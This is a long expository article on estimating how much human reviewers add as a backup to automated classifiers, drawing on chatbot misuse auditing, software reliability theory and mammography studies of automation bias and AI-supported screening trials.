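On the social network Bluesky, software assigns some moderation labels and human moderators assign others. The share of unsafe posts this system appears to catch depends heavily on which posts are checked. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) judged 4,000 posts by hand for *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* Among posts that Bluesky had already labelled, its system had necessarily caught 100 percent of the unsafe ones. Among 1,000 posts drawn at random, it had caught 12 percent of the unsafe ones. The researchers also selected 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones, and found 34.6 percent of them unsafe.

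The 12 percent figure is rough because the random sample held only about 27 unsafe posts. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow, so some of these misses may be differences of interpretation. Still, nobody could have inferred a gap this large from the labelled posts.

### How many unflagged conversations someone must read

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that labels on selected cases can't set any useful limit on how many harmful cases the classifier missed. Suppose two services have identical flagged conversations and identical verdicts on them, but 10 of the unflagged conversations are harmful at one service and all 998,910 are harmful at the other. An auditor who reads only flagged conversations sees the same evidence at both, so they must set the same limit for both. To be valid at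 the second service, that limit has to allow for every unflagged conversation being harmful, so it rules nothing out.

The auditor has to read unflagged cases and can use a simple rule to decide how many. If a random sample of n contains no harmful cases, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of harmful cases among all unflagged cases is below about 3/n. The table applies this rule to the example, treating the classifier's daily catch of 90 harmful conversations as known.

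| Unflagged conversations read, none harmful | Daily misses could be as high as | Sensitivity could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 2,399 | 1,250 | 7% |
| 30,000 | 100 | 47% |
| 300,000 | 10 | 90% |

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that to rule out m missed cases in a pool, an auditor must read a number of cases roughly proportional to the pool's size divided by m. This holds even if the auditor has read every flagged case and adapts the search along the way.

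The first row comes from the law. Lawyers who use software to find relevant documents for a court case sometimes check the documents it rejected, and *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399, which give a margin of error of two percentage points. Two percent of the chatbot's unflagged traffic is 20,000 conversations a day. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) concludes that samples of about this size may expose a major failure but can't guarantee success. Meta has a similar problem with its rarest violations and publishes only an upper limit for them. Its illustrative limit, 0.04 percent of views, would allow 400 harmful conversations in a million, four times as many as the chatbot example contains.

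The result in the last row is harder to achieve than it looks. If the classifier actually misses 10 conversations a day, a sample of 300,000 will contain about three of them. The upper limit is then about 26 misses a day, and the company can claim a sensitivity of only 78 percent. For the company to demonstrate 90 percent with a sample of this size, the classifier's true sensitivity has to be well above 90 percent.

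These figures also assume that the auditors recognise every harmful conversation they read. If they catch 80 percent, a clean sample must be a quarter larger, or 375,000 conversations, to support the same claim. The classifier must stay fixed too, so a company that uses the misses to improve it needs a fresh sample to test the new version.

At two minutes per conversation, 300,000 readings would take 10,000 hours, or a year's work for five to six people. A large AI company could afford that, but privacy may be a bigger obstacle. Meta's prevalence figures exclude private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct, which are the closest thing on its platforms to chatbot conversations.

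Language models could do much of the reading. Pinterest uses one to label between 10,000 and 100,000 sampled items a day in each policy area, at about 5 percent of the cost of human labelling, and Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it had begun using AI to help measure prevalence. A model that labelled 50,000 conversations a day would get through 300,000 in six days. But if it missed the same kinds of misuse as the classifier, it would label those conversations harmless and the sample would appear clean. Pinterest guards against this by keeping the labelling model separate from its enforcement models and having people check a random part of each sample. For harms as rare as those in the example, people would have to check hundreds of thousands of conversations before they could find misuse that both models miss.

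## Calculating the credit when human and classifier errors are linked

The reviewers in the last section's examples missed 20 percent of the harmful conversations they read, regardless of the classifier's score. Real reviewers may do worse on the conversations the classifier missed, and those conversations determine the credit.

Suppose a reviewer reads every case, and either the reviewer or the classifier can stop the harm. Let P(M) be the share of harmful cases that the classifier misses, and P(H | M) the share of those misses that the human misses too. Without the human, P(M) gets through. With the human, P(M) × P(H | M) gets through. Dividing the first by the second gives the credit:

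credit = 1 / P(H | M)

The human's overall miss rate doesn't appear in the formula. If the reviewer and the classifier each miss only 5 of 100 harmful cases, and 4 of those cases are the same, the credit is 5/4, or 1.25.

The formula covers cases that never reach a reviewer if each one is counted as a human miss. P(H | M) then equals 1 − b × s, as in the last section, but s must be the reviewers' sensitivity on the classifier's misses, which may be much lower than their sensitivity on harmful cases in general.

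Recent theory often leaves out the link between human and classifier errors. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes that reviewers make no errors. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) assumes that human and machine errors are independent among cases with the same true answer, but acknowledges that this may not hold in many real deployments.

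### Hard cases are hard for both

A classifier and a reviewer can err on the same cases even when each judges without the other's verdict, because some cases are harder than others. In this invented example, a tenth of harmful conversations are veiled and the rest are plain. Within each group, the classifier's errors are independent of the reviewer's.

| Harmful conversations | Share | Classifier misses | Reviewer misses | Both miss |
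|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 5% | 15% | 0.75% |
| Veiled | 10% | 55% | 65% | 35.75% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 20% | 4.25% |

The classifier and the reviewer miss the same case 4.25 percent of the time, but multiplying the averages in the bottom row gives only 2 percent. The difference of 2.25 percentage points is the covariance of the two miss rates, which is positive when cases that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Here it cuts the credit from 5 to 2.4, even though nothing has influenced the reviewer.

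Software engineers worked this out in the 1980s, when they hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, review a model by Eckhardt and Lee that gives each input a difficulty, the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. The probability that two independently written programs both fail is then the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. The programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard. In 1986, Knight and Leveson ran 27 programs on a million test cases and found that they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Even so, groups of three programs that voted were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs.

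That variance, which applies to programs written in the same way, can never be negative. For channels built by different methods, the extra term is a covariance, which can be negative if each channel is strong where the other is weak. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that using diverse methods makes simultaneous failures less likely. Their result is the best theoretical argument for adding a human reviewer to a classifier.

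People seem to differ from models more than models differ from each other. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of detecting synthetic legal evidence, had four AI models and a group of people judge 999 images. The correlation in correctness was 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of models, but only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. Even a weak correlation can greatly reduce the credit when misses are rare. If a classifier misses 10 percent of harmful cases, a reviewer misses 20 percent, and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, the reviewer will miss 56 percent of the harmful cases the classifier misses, which gives a credit of 1.8. Misuse review may have a quite different correlation, but a correlation that seems low doesn't justify assuming independence.

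### A model from breast cancer screening

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) models specialists who read breast X-rays with the help of software. The software marks features that the reader should examine, and the reader decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. The model covers only patients who have cancer, so every failure is a miss.

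Their first version, parallel detection, follows the intended procedure. The reader examines the X-ray alone, then looks at the software's marks and reconsiders. Someone has to notice the relevant feature, and either the reader or the tool can do that. The reader alone then has to classify it correctly. If all these failures were independent, the probability of missing a cancer would be:

P(tool misses) × P(reader overlooks) + P(reader misclassifies) × [1 − P(tool misses) × P(reader overlooks)]

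If the tool misses 10 percent of cancers, and the reader overlooks 20 percent and misclassifies 5 percent of those that either one detects, together they miss 6.9 percent, assuming their detection failures are independent. If the same cancers tend to be hard for both, the chance that both fail to detect a cancer is the product of their failure rates plus a covariance. With the covariance of 2.25 percentage points from the table above, the combined miss rate rises to 9.0 percent.

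Strigini and colleagues concluded that this version was unsuitable. They did not expect the failures to be independent, and it was unclear whether anyone could estimate the covariance. The plentiful data on unaided reading might not give the right error rates for the reader, because the tool's presence might change them. Noticing and classifying may not be separate steps in a reader's mind, so researchers can't observe where one ends and the other begins. A reader might also judge a feature differently because the software had marked it. Readers may not follow the procedure either, and may look at the X-ray and the marks together, perhaps without realising it.

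The second version, sequential operation, makes no assumption about how the reader uses the tool. It gives the reader one miss rate for cancers the tool has marked and another for cancers it has missed:

P(reader misses) = P(reader misses | tool succeeds) × P(tool succeeds) + P(reader misses | tool misses) × P(tool misses)

The authors apply this equation to each class of cases and weight the results by how common each class is. Their example has two classes and uses hypothetical numbers, though they consider the orders of magnitude realistic.

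| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in the trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cancers in the field | 90% | 10% |
| Tool misses | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses when the tool has missed | 18% | 90% |
| Reader misses when the tool has succeeded | 14% | 40% |

Readers miss 14.3 percent of the easy cancers and 60.5 percent of the difficult ones. Overall, they miss 23.5 percent in the trial and 18.9 percent in the field, because a larger share of the cancers in the trial are difficult.

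The credit depends on the reader's miss rate for cancers the tool misses, which we can calculate from the same table. Of 1,000 cancers in the field, the tool misses 63 easy ones and 41 difficult ones. The reader misses about 11 of the 63 and 37 of the 41, which is 48 of 104, or 46 percent. The tool marks the other 896, and the reader misses about 141 of those, or 16 percent.

The reader therefore earns a credit of about 2.2 as a backup for the tool's misses. Calculating the credit from the reader's overall miss rate of 18.9 percent would give 5.3 instead. With the trial's mix of cases, the reader misses 61 percent of the cases the tool misses, and the credit is only 1.6, although neither the reader nor the tool has changed. Chatbot users could cause a similar shift by learning to disguise their requests.

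The credit of 2.2 counts only rescues. In screening, the reader makes the final decision, so the patients with those 141 marked cancers also get no further tests. Similarly, in misuse review, a correct flag that the reviewer dismisses leads to no action if the company acts only on confirmed flags.

### Shared difficulty or influence?

Strigini and colleagues define an index, t(x), for each class of cases x as the reader's miss rate when the tool has missed minus the reader's miss rate when the tool has succeeded. A value of 1 means the reader is right exactly when the tool is right, and 0 means the reader does equally well either way. In the example, t(x) is 0.04 for easy cancers and 0.5 for difficult ones.

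Two different explanations fit the same numbers, so 0.5 may not measure how strongly the tool sways the reader. In an example with 100 difficult cancers, the tool misses 41.

- **Influence.** All 100 are equally hard, and unaided readers would miss about 60 percent of them. A mark lowers the miss rate to 40 percent, and the absence of a mark raises it to 90 percent.
- **Shared difficulty.** The 41 are fainter than the rest. Readers miss 90 percent of the 41 and 40 percent of the other 59, with or without the software.

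The paper recognises the problem and suggests "coherence index" as the safer name for t(x). Splitting the cases into finer classes helps only partly. In the field example, suppose the reader always missed 14 percent of easy cancers and 40 percent of difficult ones, whatever the tool did. The reader would then miss 24 percent of the tool's misses because many of them are difficult. The remaining 22 points of the 46 percent could come from influence or from differences in difficulty that the two classes don't capture.

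Having readers examine the 41 missed cancers without the software would show whether influence or difficulty is the explanation. They would miss about 60 percent if it is influence and 90 percent if it is difficulty. The two problems need different remedies. Hiding the tool's output would raise the credit on these cancers from 1.1 to 1.7 if influence is the cause, but would not change it if difficulty is. In that case, the reader needs better evidence or the tool needs to fail on different cancers.

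Comparing readers with an unaided baseline also reveals effects that t(x) doesn't measure. Readers who distrust the tool and ignore its marks would have a t(x) of zero, but the marks might still distract them and make them worse at everything.

*How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) uses data of this kind, from 50 readers who each judged the same 180 cases with and without the software. It defines a cancer's difficulty as the share of unaided readers who missed it. The software correctly marked about four fifths of the easier cancers but only about a quarter of those that at least half the unaided readers missed. The software's influence on readers can't explain that pattern, because the unaided readers saw no marks. A handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, concludes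 that the data suggest both shared difficulty and influence.

A company can estimate how a classifier's recommendation changes the human error rate without having every case read twice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is enough to choose at random which cases come with a recommendation. This works even when the human's decision hides some of the outcomes, as bans do, provided that the recommendation affects the outcome only through that decision. In the paper's trial, a judge in Wisconsin saw a risk assessment for a random subset of bail hearings. The judge's decisions agreed with the assessment's recommendations about 6 percentage points more often when it was visible, but were no more accurate.

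### How many cases a measurement needs

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a ratio for measuring dependence between an AI system that writes software and whoever checks it. Adapted to misuse review, the ratio is the reviewers' miss rate on harmful cases that the classifier missed, divided by their miss rate on harmful cases chosen without regard to the classifier. A ratio of 1 means the errors are independent. Dividing the credit calculated under independence by this ratio corrects for dependence. In the screening example, the ratio is about 2.5, which reduces the credit from 5.3 to 2.2.

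*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes an audit for hospitals in which clinicians record a diagnosis before they see a language model's suggestion. Evaluators then count the cases that both got wrong. In the paper's invented example of 1,000 cases, clinicians err on 9.5 percent, the model errs on 7.5 percent, and both err on 1.5 percent. If the errors were independent, both would err on only 0.71 percent, so the ratio of the two joint error rates is 2.1. By the credit formula, clinicians would have a credit of 5 as a check on the model, rather than the 10.5 calculated from their error rate alone.

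Showing that errors are close to independent takes far more cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if the ratio is above 1.2, and collecting more data if the uncertainty range includes 1.2. At the error rates in their example, a clinician and a model with independent errors would pass only 3 percent of audits with 1,000 cases and 60 percent of audits with 20,000. An AI company measuring only misses would need that many harmful cases, because misses can't occur on harmless ones.

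A second round of the audit should then use clinicians who can see the model's answer. The first round measures how often clinicians and the model err together because a case is hard for both. Any increase in shared errors in the second round shows the added effect of seeing the model's answer.

### Priming in the uncertain band

Reviewers caught 16 of the 20 harmful conversations in their queue from the last section's uncertain band. This cut total misses from 30 to 14, for a credit of 30/14, or about 2.1.

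Now suppose the review screen shows a middling score and the label "low severity", which reassures the reviewers, and they miss half of the 20. Total misses rise to 20, and the credit drops to 1.5. In THERP, an increase in the reviewers' miss rate from 20 to 50 percent falls between moderate and high dependence.

Priming also weakens other improvements. With unprimed reviewers, widening the band to include nine tenths of the classifier's misses would have raised the credit from 2.1 to 3.6. With primed reviewers it reaches only 1.8, so the company would pay for a much longer queue and still get less credit than with unprimed reviewers and the original band.

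The effect could be the opposite if knowing that the system flagged a conversation makes reviewers suspicious. If they caught 18 of the 20, the credit would be 2.5, but they would probably also judge more harmless conversations to be misuse.

Even a reviewer who weighs the score sensibly can go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a worker who adds an AI's evidence to their own as if the two were independent. If the worker trusts the AI fully and already has more than half of its evidence, a more capable AI can make the worker less accurate. A reviewer who reads the same message that the classifier scored shares much of the classifier's evidence.

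In this model, double counting lowers average accuracy only slightly. The formulas imply that a worker who is right 76 percent of the time alone would fall to about 75 percent at worst, when the worker fully trusts an AI that adds no new information. People may also trust AI less than this worst case assumes. Kong and colleagues estimate that 643 people answering multiple-choice questions gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. But they measure average accuracy, while a safety argument depends on the much smaller set of cases that the classifier gets wrong.

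### Links that remain under blind review

Hiding the score stops the classifier from influencing how reviewers read a case, but reviewers can still influence the classifier if it is trained on their decisions. Meta uses every decision its reviewers make to train its technology. Its *How enforcement technology works* says that this includes cases where a new system has low confidence and reviewers make the final decision.

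If reviewers keep mistaking a coded threat for slang and dismissing it, a classifier trained on those dismissals learns to give the phrase a low score. A reviewer who later gets a conversation containing the phrase will probably dismiss it for the same reason as before, even without seeing the score. Random errors by individual reviewers tend to cancel out over many labels, but shared habits do not. A classifier that copied its reviewers perfectly would miss exactly what they miss, so the reviewers' credit would be one.

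Models can acquire such habits without being trained on reviewers' labels. Amoei and colleagues note that a language model trained largely on human-written medical text may learn the mental shortcuts that mislead clinicians.

Quality scoring can also link reviewers' errors to the classifier's. iQor, a company that supplies moderators to online platforms, advertises "calibrated QA scoring" and coaching that flags "judgment drift before it becomes a pattern". Its teams also produce training data for automated moderation. This kind of scoring can catch careless work, but its effect on reviewers' independence depends on where the correct answers come from. If they come from earlier verdicts, by the classifier or by people who saw its output, a reviewer loses points for spotting a harm that everyone else missed. Reviewers who want good scores therefore have reason to predict the usual verdict,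 even when nobody shows it to them.

Finally, blind review can't close gaps in the written policy that the reviewer and the classifier both apply.

### When the classifier improves

The sequential model can help predict the effect of a better tool, within limits. If the reader's two miss rates stay fixed, even a perfect tool would leave readers missing 16.6 percent of cancers in the field, compared with 18.9 percent now. Strigini and colleagues also calculate the effect of cutting the tool's misses to a tenth in only one class.

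| Tool | Tool misses | Reader misses, all cancers | Reader misses, of the tool's misses | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.4% | 18.9% | 46% | 2.2 |
| Improved on easy cancers | 4.7% | 18.7% | 80% | 1.2 |
| Improved on difficult cancers | 6.7% | 17.1% | 22% | 4.5 |

The first improvement more than halves the tool's misses but barely helps patients, because readers were already catching most of the cancers involved. It also nearly eliminates the readers' credit as a backup, since almost all the remaining misses are cancers that readers miss too. The paper advises designers to concentrate on reasonably common cases where t(x) is high. A company that improves its classifier but keeps the old credit for its reviewers could be badly wrong, even if the reviewers work as before.

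Reviewers may not work as before, though, and the model can't predict how they will change. Suppose a classifier misses 20 of 100 harmful conversations, all 20 reach reviewers, and the reviewers catch half. A new version misses only 12, but the reviewers come to trust it and catch just 2 of those. Ten harmful conversations get through either way, but the credit falls from 2 to 1.2. Amoei and colleagues use the term "complementarity drift" both when a model's errors move towards the cases that people also get wrong and when people learn to defer to the model.

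Experience with a tool may not protect against this. Alberdi and colleagues point out that readers learn through experience that the tool can fail, but also that it is usually right. Readers learn to recognise its failures mostly on cases they judge well themselves, where they need the least help.

The direction of the change is also uncertain. Strigini and colleagues suggest that readers might become less attentive as the tool improves, but also that its misses may be too rare for them to notice the improvement. The model describes a single reader and omits the trade-off between misses and false alarms, which was left for later work. This omission matters for misuse review because a classifier can reduce its misses by flagging more harmless conversations, and the extra reading may change how reviewers judge the rest of the queue.

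## Experiments on expert mammogram readers given wrong prompts

How much protection a human backup adds depends on how often people miss the cases that the machine missed. Researchers can measure this directly in breast screening, where expert readers look for rare cancers with the help of software that marks suspicious areas. A biopsy or a clear result at the next screening later shows whether each woman had cancer. Researchers can therefore select mammograms with cancers that the software missed, show them to readers and count how many cancers the readers also miss.

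### Twenty readers with prompts, nineteen without

The trial of 50 readers and 180 cases described in the last section included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed, too few for a good estimate. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). Thirty were cancers, and the software had missed 20 of them. It had put no marks on nine of those 20 and had marked the other 11 only in the wrong places.

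The researchers did not want readers to notice how much worse the software had become, because readers might then have used it differently. They therefore kept the size of the set and the number of correctly marked cancers close to those in the original trial. They also repeated the trial's instructions to examine the films as usual before looking at the prompts. Twenty readers from the trial judged the cases with prompts and recalled only 52 percent of the patients with cancer for more tests.

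That was far below the usual figure of about 80 percent. Either the prompts had misled the readers or the cancers were unusually hard to see. To find out which, the team gave the same cases to 19 other readers without prompts. The table shows the share of correct decisions in each group.

| Cases | With prompts | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers marked only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
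| 9 cancers left unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| 12 normal cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 normal cases without marks | 94% | 88% |

The gaps for the unmarked and wrongly marked cancers are statistically significant, but the team could not assign readers to the two groups at random because it planned the unaided group only after seeing the first results. The unaided readers did nine points better even on the correctly marked cancers, where prompts should have helped. If that difference reflects the people rather than the software, the prompts can account for only 16 of the 25 points on unmarked cancers and 4 of the 13 on wrongly marked ones. However, 12 of the 20 prompted readers were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 unaided ones, so the prompted group was not obviously weaker.

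Six senior readers from the unaided group reviewed the 30 cancers again, this time knowing where each one was. With their help, the researchers classed six cancers as probably undetectable on a mammogram, four of them unmarked. With those six excluded, prompted readers still recalled fewer of the unmarked cancers than unaided readers did (33 percent versus 54 percent), but only five unmarked cancers remained. One of these, which 16 of the 20 prompted readers recalled, accounts for about half of that group's correct decisions on the five.

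A recall can also be correct by luck, when the reader reacts to something other than the cancer. This may have happened with two of the cancers that the senior readers thought almost nobody would find. No prompted reader recalled either one, but six unaided readers recalled one and four recalled the other. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, checked the paper forms from the original trial and found that about 13.5 percent of recalls for the less obvious cancers were based on a feature that was not the cancer, and that this share was the same with and without prompts.

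### Three credits from one experiment

Crediting the reader as a backup for cancers the software leaves unmarked requires choosing one of the experiment's three candidates for the human miss rate. The credit is 1 divided by the chosen rate.

| Miss rate used | All 30 cancers | Without the six probably undetectable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided readers, all cancers | 32%, credit 3.1 | 27%, credit 3.7 |
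| Unaided readers, unmarked cancers | 54%, credit 1.9 | 46%, credit 2.2 |
| Prompted readers, unmarked cancers | 79%, credit 1.3 | 67%, credit 1.5 |

The credit of 3.1 depends on the assumption that the cancers the software leaves unmarked are no harder for people to find than the others. Replacing the overall miss rate with the rate for unmarked cancers removes that assumption and lowers the credit to 1.9. This figure still depends on the assumption that readers judge an image the same way whether or not they have seen the software's output. Using the prompted readers' miss rate removes that assumption too and lowers the credit to 1.3.

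Part of the drop from 1.9 to 1.3 may come from differences between the two groups of people. If the prompted readers would have done nine points worse anyway, correcting for that raises their credit only from 1.3 to 1.4. The starting figure of 3.1 is also probably lower than a safety argument would use, because the researchers filled the set with difficult cancers. The usual sensitivity of 80 percent would give a credit of 5.

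A mark in the wrong place did less harm than no mark. For the 11 wrongly marked cancers, the credit was 2.9 for unaided reading and 2.1 for prompted reading. Across all 20 cancers that the software missed, it was 2.3 unaided and 1.6 prompted.

### The same readers with and without a modern AI

The software in these experiments dates from around 2000. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with a current commercial AI. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases without AI and judged them again with AI six weeks later. Because the same readers judged the cases both ways, the comparison avoids the problem of unequal groups. The AI had missed 14 of the cancers. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it, which corresponds to a fall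 in credit from about 3.4 to 1.6.

All the readers worked without AI first, so the effect of the AI can't be separated from anything else that changed between the two rounds. Memory of the cases is an unlikely cause of the fall, since it would presumably have helped readers the second time. A general reluctance to recall patients is harder to rule out, because readers also recalled fewer patients in normal cases that the AI had wrongly marked. The share of these cases they correctly left alone rose from 21 to 39 percent. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the readers had little experience with AI, and people who use it daily might behave differently.

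The handbook chapter by Alberdi and colleagues reports similar results from two older American studies. In one, 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without software, and were less likely to act on visible cancers that it had not marked. In the other, researchers altered the prompts shown to seven radiologists, who missed more of the unmarked cancers when the prompts were less accurate.

### Lapsed attention or sensible use of evidence

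One explanation is that readers search less carefully when the software finds nothing. In laboratory simulations of flight monitoring, students often failed to act on a problem that an automated aid did not report, even though other instruments showed it and the experimenters had told them those instruments were fully reliable. Psychologists interpreted this as a loss of vigilance. Eye tracking gives some support for the same process in mammography. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers studied by Taib and colleagues fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. This drop of about 6 percent seems small next to the 32-point fall in sensitivity, but a reader can miss a cancer by skipping just one place.

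The other explanation is that readers see the abnormality but take the missing mark as evidence that it is harmless. This can be rational. In the 2004 experiment, the software left 60 percent of the normal cases unmarked but only 30 percent of the cancers. A missing mark should halve the odds of cancer, so a reader who thinks an ambiguous shadow has a one in two chance of being cancer should lower that to one in three. Readers who do this consistently will make better decisions on average, but they will be a weaker backup, because the adjustment pushes them towards the wrong answer on every cancer the software leaves unmarked.

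Several observations favor this second account:

- Researchers who watched readers at work saw them use a missing prompt as grounds for not recalling a patient. The tool's label warned against exactly this.
- In the original trial, readers who had been unsure about a normal case without prompts tended to move towards "no recall" with them.
- The AI in the 2026 study displayed a suspicion score beside each mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly picked out something on it without AI, and only two did with AI. The low scores may have reassured them.

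The handbook chapter also suggests that readers who know the software will give a second opinion may lean towards "no recall" from the start and wait for a prompt to change their minds. These readers could follow the official procedure fully and still depend on the software, because they would not need to reverse a decision to recall when a prompt is missing.

The data do not show how much each process contributes. In the analysis of the trial's paper forms, readers using the software were 4.7 percentage points less likely to mark an unprompted cancer feature and 3.7 points less likely to rate one as suspicious. But a blank space on a form can mean either that the reader overlooked the feature or that they saw it and dismissed it. Both effects are much smaller than the 25-point gap in the 2004 experiment. The trial compared the same readers with and without prompts in random order, and its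 cases were not selected to make the software fail, so the 25-point gap may be closer to an upper limit than to a typical value.

Reminders to stay alert might help a reader whose attention has lapsed, but they would do little for one who is weighing the evidence sensibly, since an unmarked image looks safe when the tool marks nearly everything. Alberdi and colleagues object to the word "complacency", which is common in research on automation, and argue that dependence on prompts may be an inevitable result of a demanding task and a tool that produces many false marks.

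### Which readers the software helped and harmed

The original trial found no significant effect of the software on readers' average sensitivity, but Povyakalo and colleagues showed that prompts raised sensitivity in some cases and lowered it in others. They scored each reader's skill without prompts as the share of cancers recalled minus the share of normal patients recalled. Prompts raised the 44 less skilled readers' sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered the six most skilled readers' sensitivity on the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points.

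Without prompts, those six readers had recalled 40 percent of the difficult cancers, and the prompts lowered that to about 26 percent. Less skilled readers had recalled 29 percent without prompts, so the best readers lost their whole advantage over them on the cancers where a backup matters most.

The evidence that wrong prompts harmed the best readers comes from only about 90 decisions, and the researchers chose the cutoffs for skill and difficulty after looking at the data. People selected because they did well once also tend to do a little worse the next time. The researchers doubt that this explains much of the drop, because their skill score was only weakly related to how many cancers a reader recalled. Even so, the result is a reason to check whether the most able reviewers resist a misleading tool before assuming that they will.

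A more recent experiment seems at first to contradict this. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI. The first ten of these supplied ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

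| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggested rating was wrong but almost none when it was right. Even so, the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong rating. Nobody read the images without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, so some of those errors may have been due to difficult images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the AI was simulated, so the study measures how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI.

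A smaller experiment in Milan, with six radiologists, used less obvious errors. The researchers secretly moved 30 percent of an AI's ratings by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The radiologists showed automation bias in 36 percent of the cases where the altered advice conflicted with the evidence, according to a summary by Human-AI Coevolution. The least experienced radiologists were the most susceptible.

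These results may fit together if experience protects people better against false alarms than against misses. In Dratsch's study, the inexperienced radiologists differed most clearly from the more experienced ones when the AI rated an image as more suspicious than it was. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found something similar for brain scans. When an AI wrongly marked a harmless blood vessel, inexperienced readers called only 7 of 30 scans unremarkable, compared with 19 without AI, while the number did not change for very experienced readers. An expert can inspect a false mark and see that nothing is there, but when the AI misses a cancer, there is no mark to inspect. The experienced readers in the 2026 mammography study missed far more of the cancers that their AI had missed.

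### Trials in which AI decides how many people read a case

All these experiments deliberately included many machine errors. Such errors are less common in ordinary screening, and AI can improve the overall result even if it makes readers worse at catching its misses.

The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10, and those that scored 10 went to two radiologists while the rest went to one. The radiologists could see the scores, and the AI marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images.

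*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without it. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that screening in the AI group detected 29 percent more cancers and needed 44 percent less reading by radiologists.

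Cancers missed at screening show up later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next round. The AI group had 82 and the control group had 93. That difference could easily be due to chance, though the trial established that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse. Most of the gain in sensitivity therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening.

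MASAI doesn't contradict the experiments on wrong prompts, because it measures how many cancers are found in total, not how well readers catch the ones the AI misses. As an invented example, suppose that 100 women have cancer and the AI marks 90 of the cancers. Readers working alone would find 72 of those 90 and 5 of the 10 unmarked ones, or 77 in all. With AI, they find 80 of the 90 but only 2 of the 10, or 82 in all. Total misses fall from 23 to 18, even though the readers' credit as a backup, the factor by which they reduce the AI's misses, drops from 2 to 1.25.

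Eye tracking shows how both effects could come from the same change in behavior. In a study described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI, they were more accurate and spent longer looking at the real lesions. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* reports that they also looked at less of the rest of the breast. Drawing readers' eyes to the AI's marks helps when the marks are right, but it leaves less time for anything the AI missed.

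MASAI changed the number of readers, the scores they saw and the marks on the images at once, so its main results do not separate the effects of these changes. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that the team is now running the same AI on the control group's images to compare readers' errors on low-scoring and high-scoring examinations.

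Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the AI's findings from the radiologists during their first reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists and the AI each examined every mammogram, and a case that any of them flagged went to a consensus discussion. All three together found 269 cancers. Two radiologists would have found 250, and one radiologist with the AI 261, AuntMinnie reports. Pairing a radiologist with a different kind of reader would thus have found slightly more cancers than pairing two radiologists. The AI alone would have found 246, so the radiologists caught at least 23 cancers that it missed. How well they work as a backup remains unknown without a count of the cancers that all three missed.

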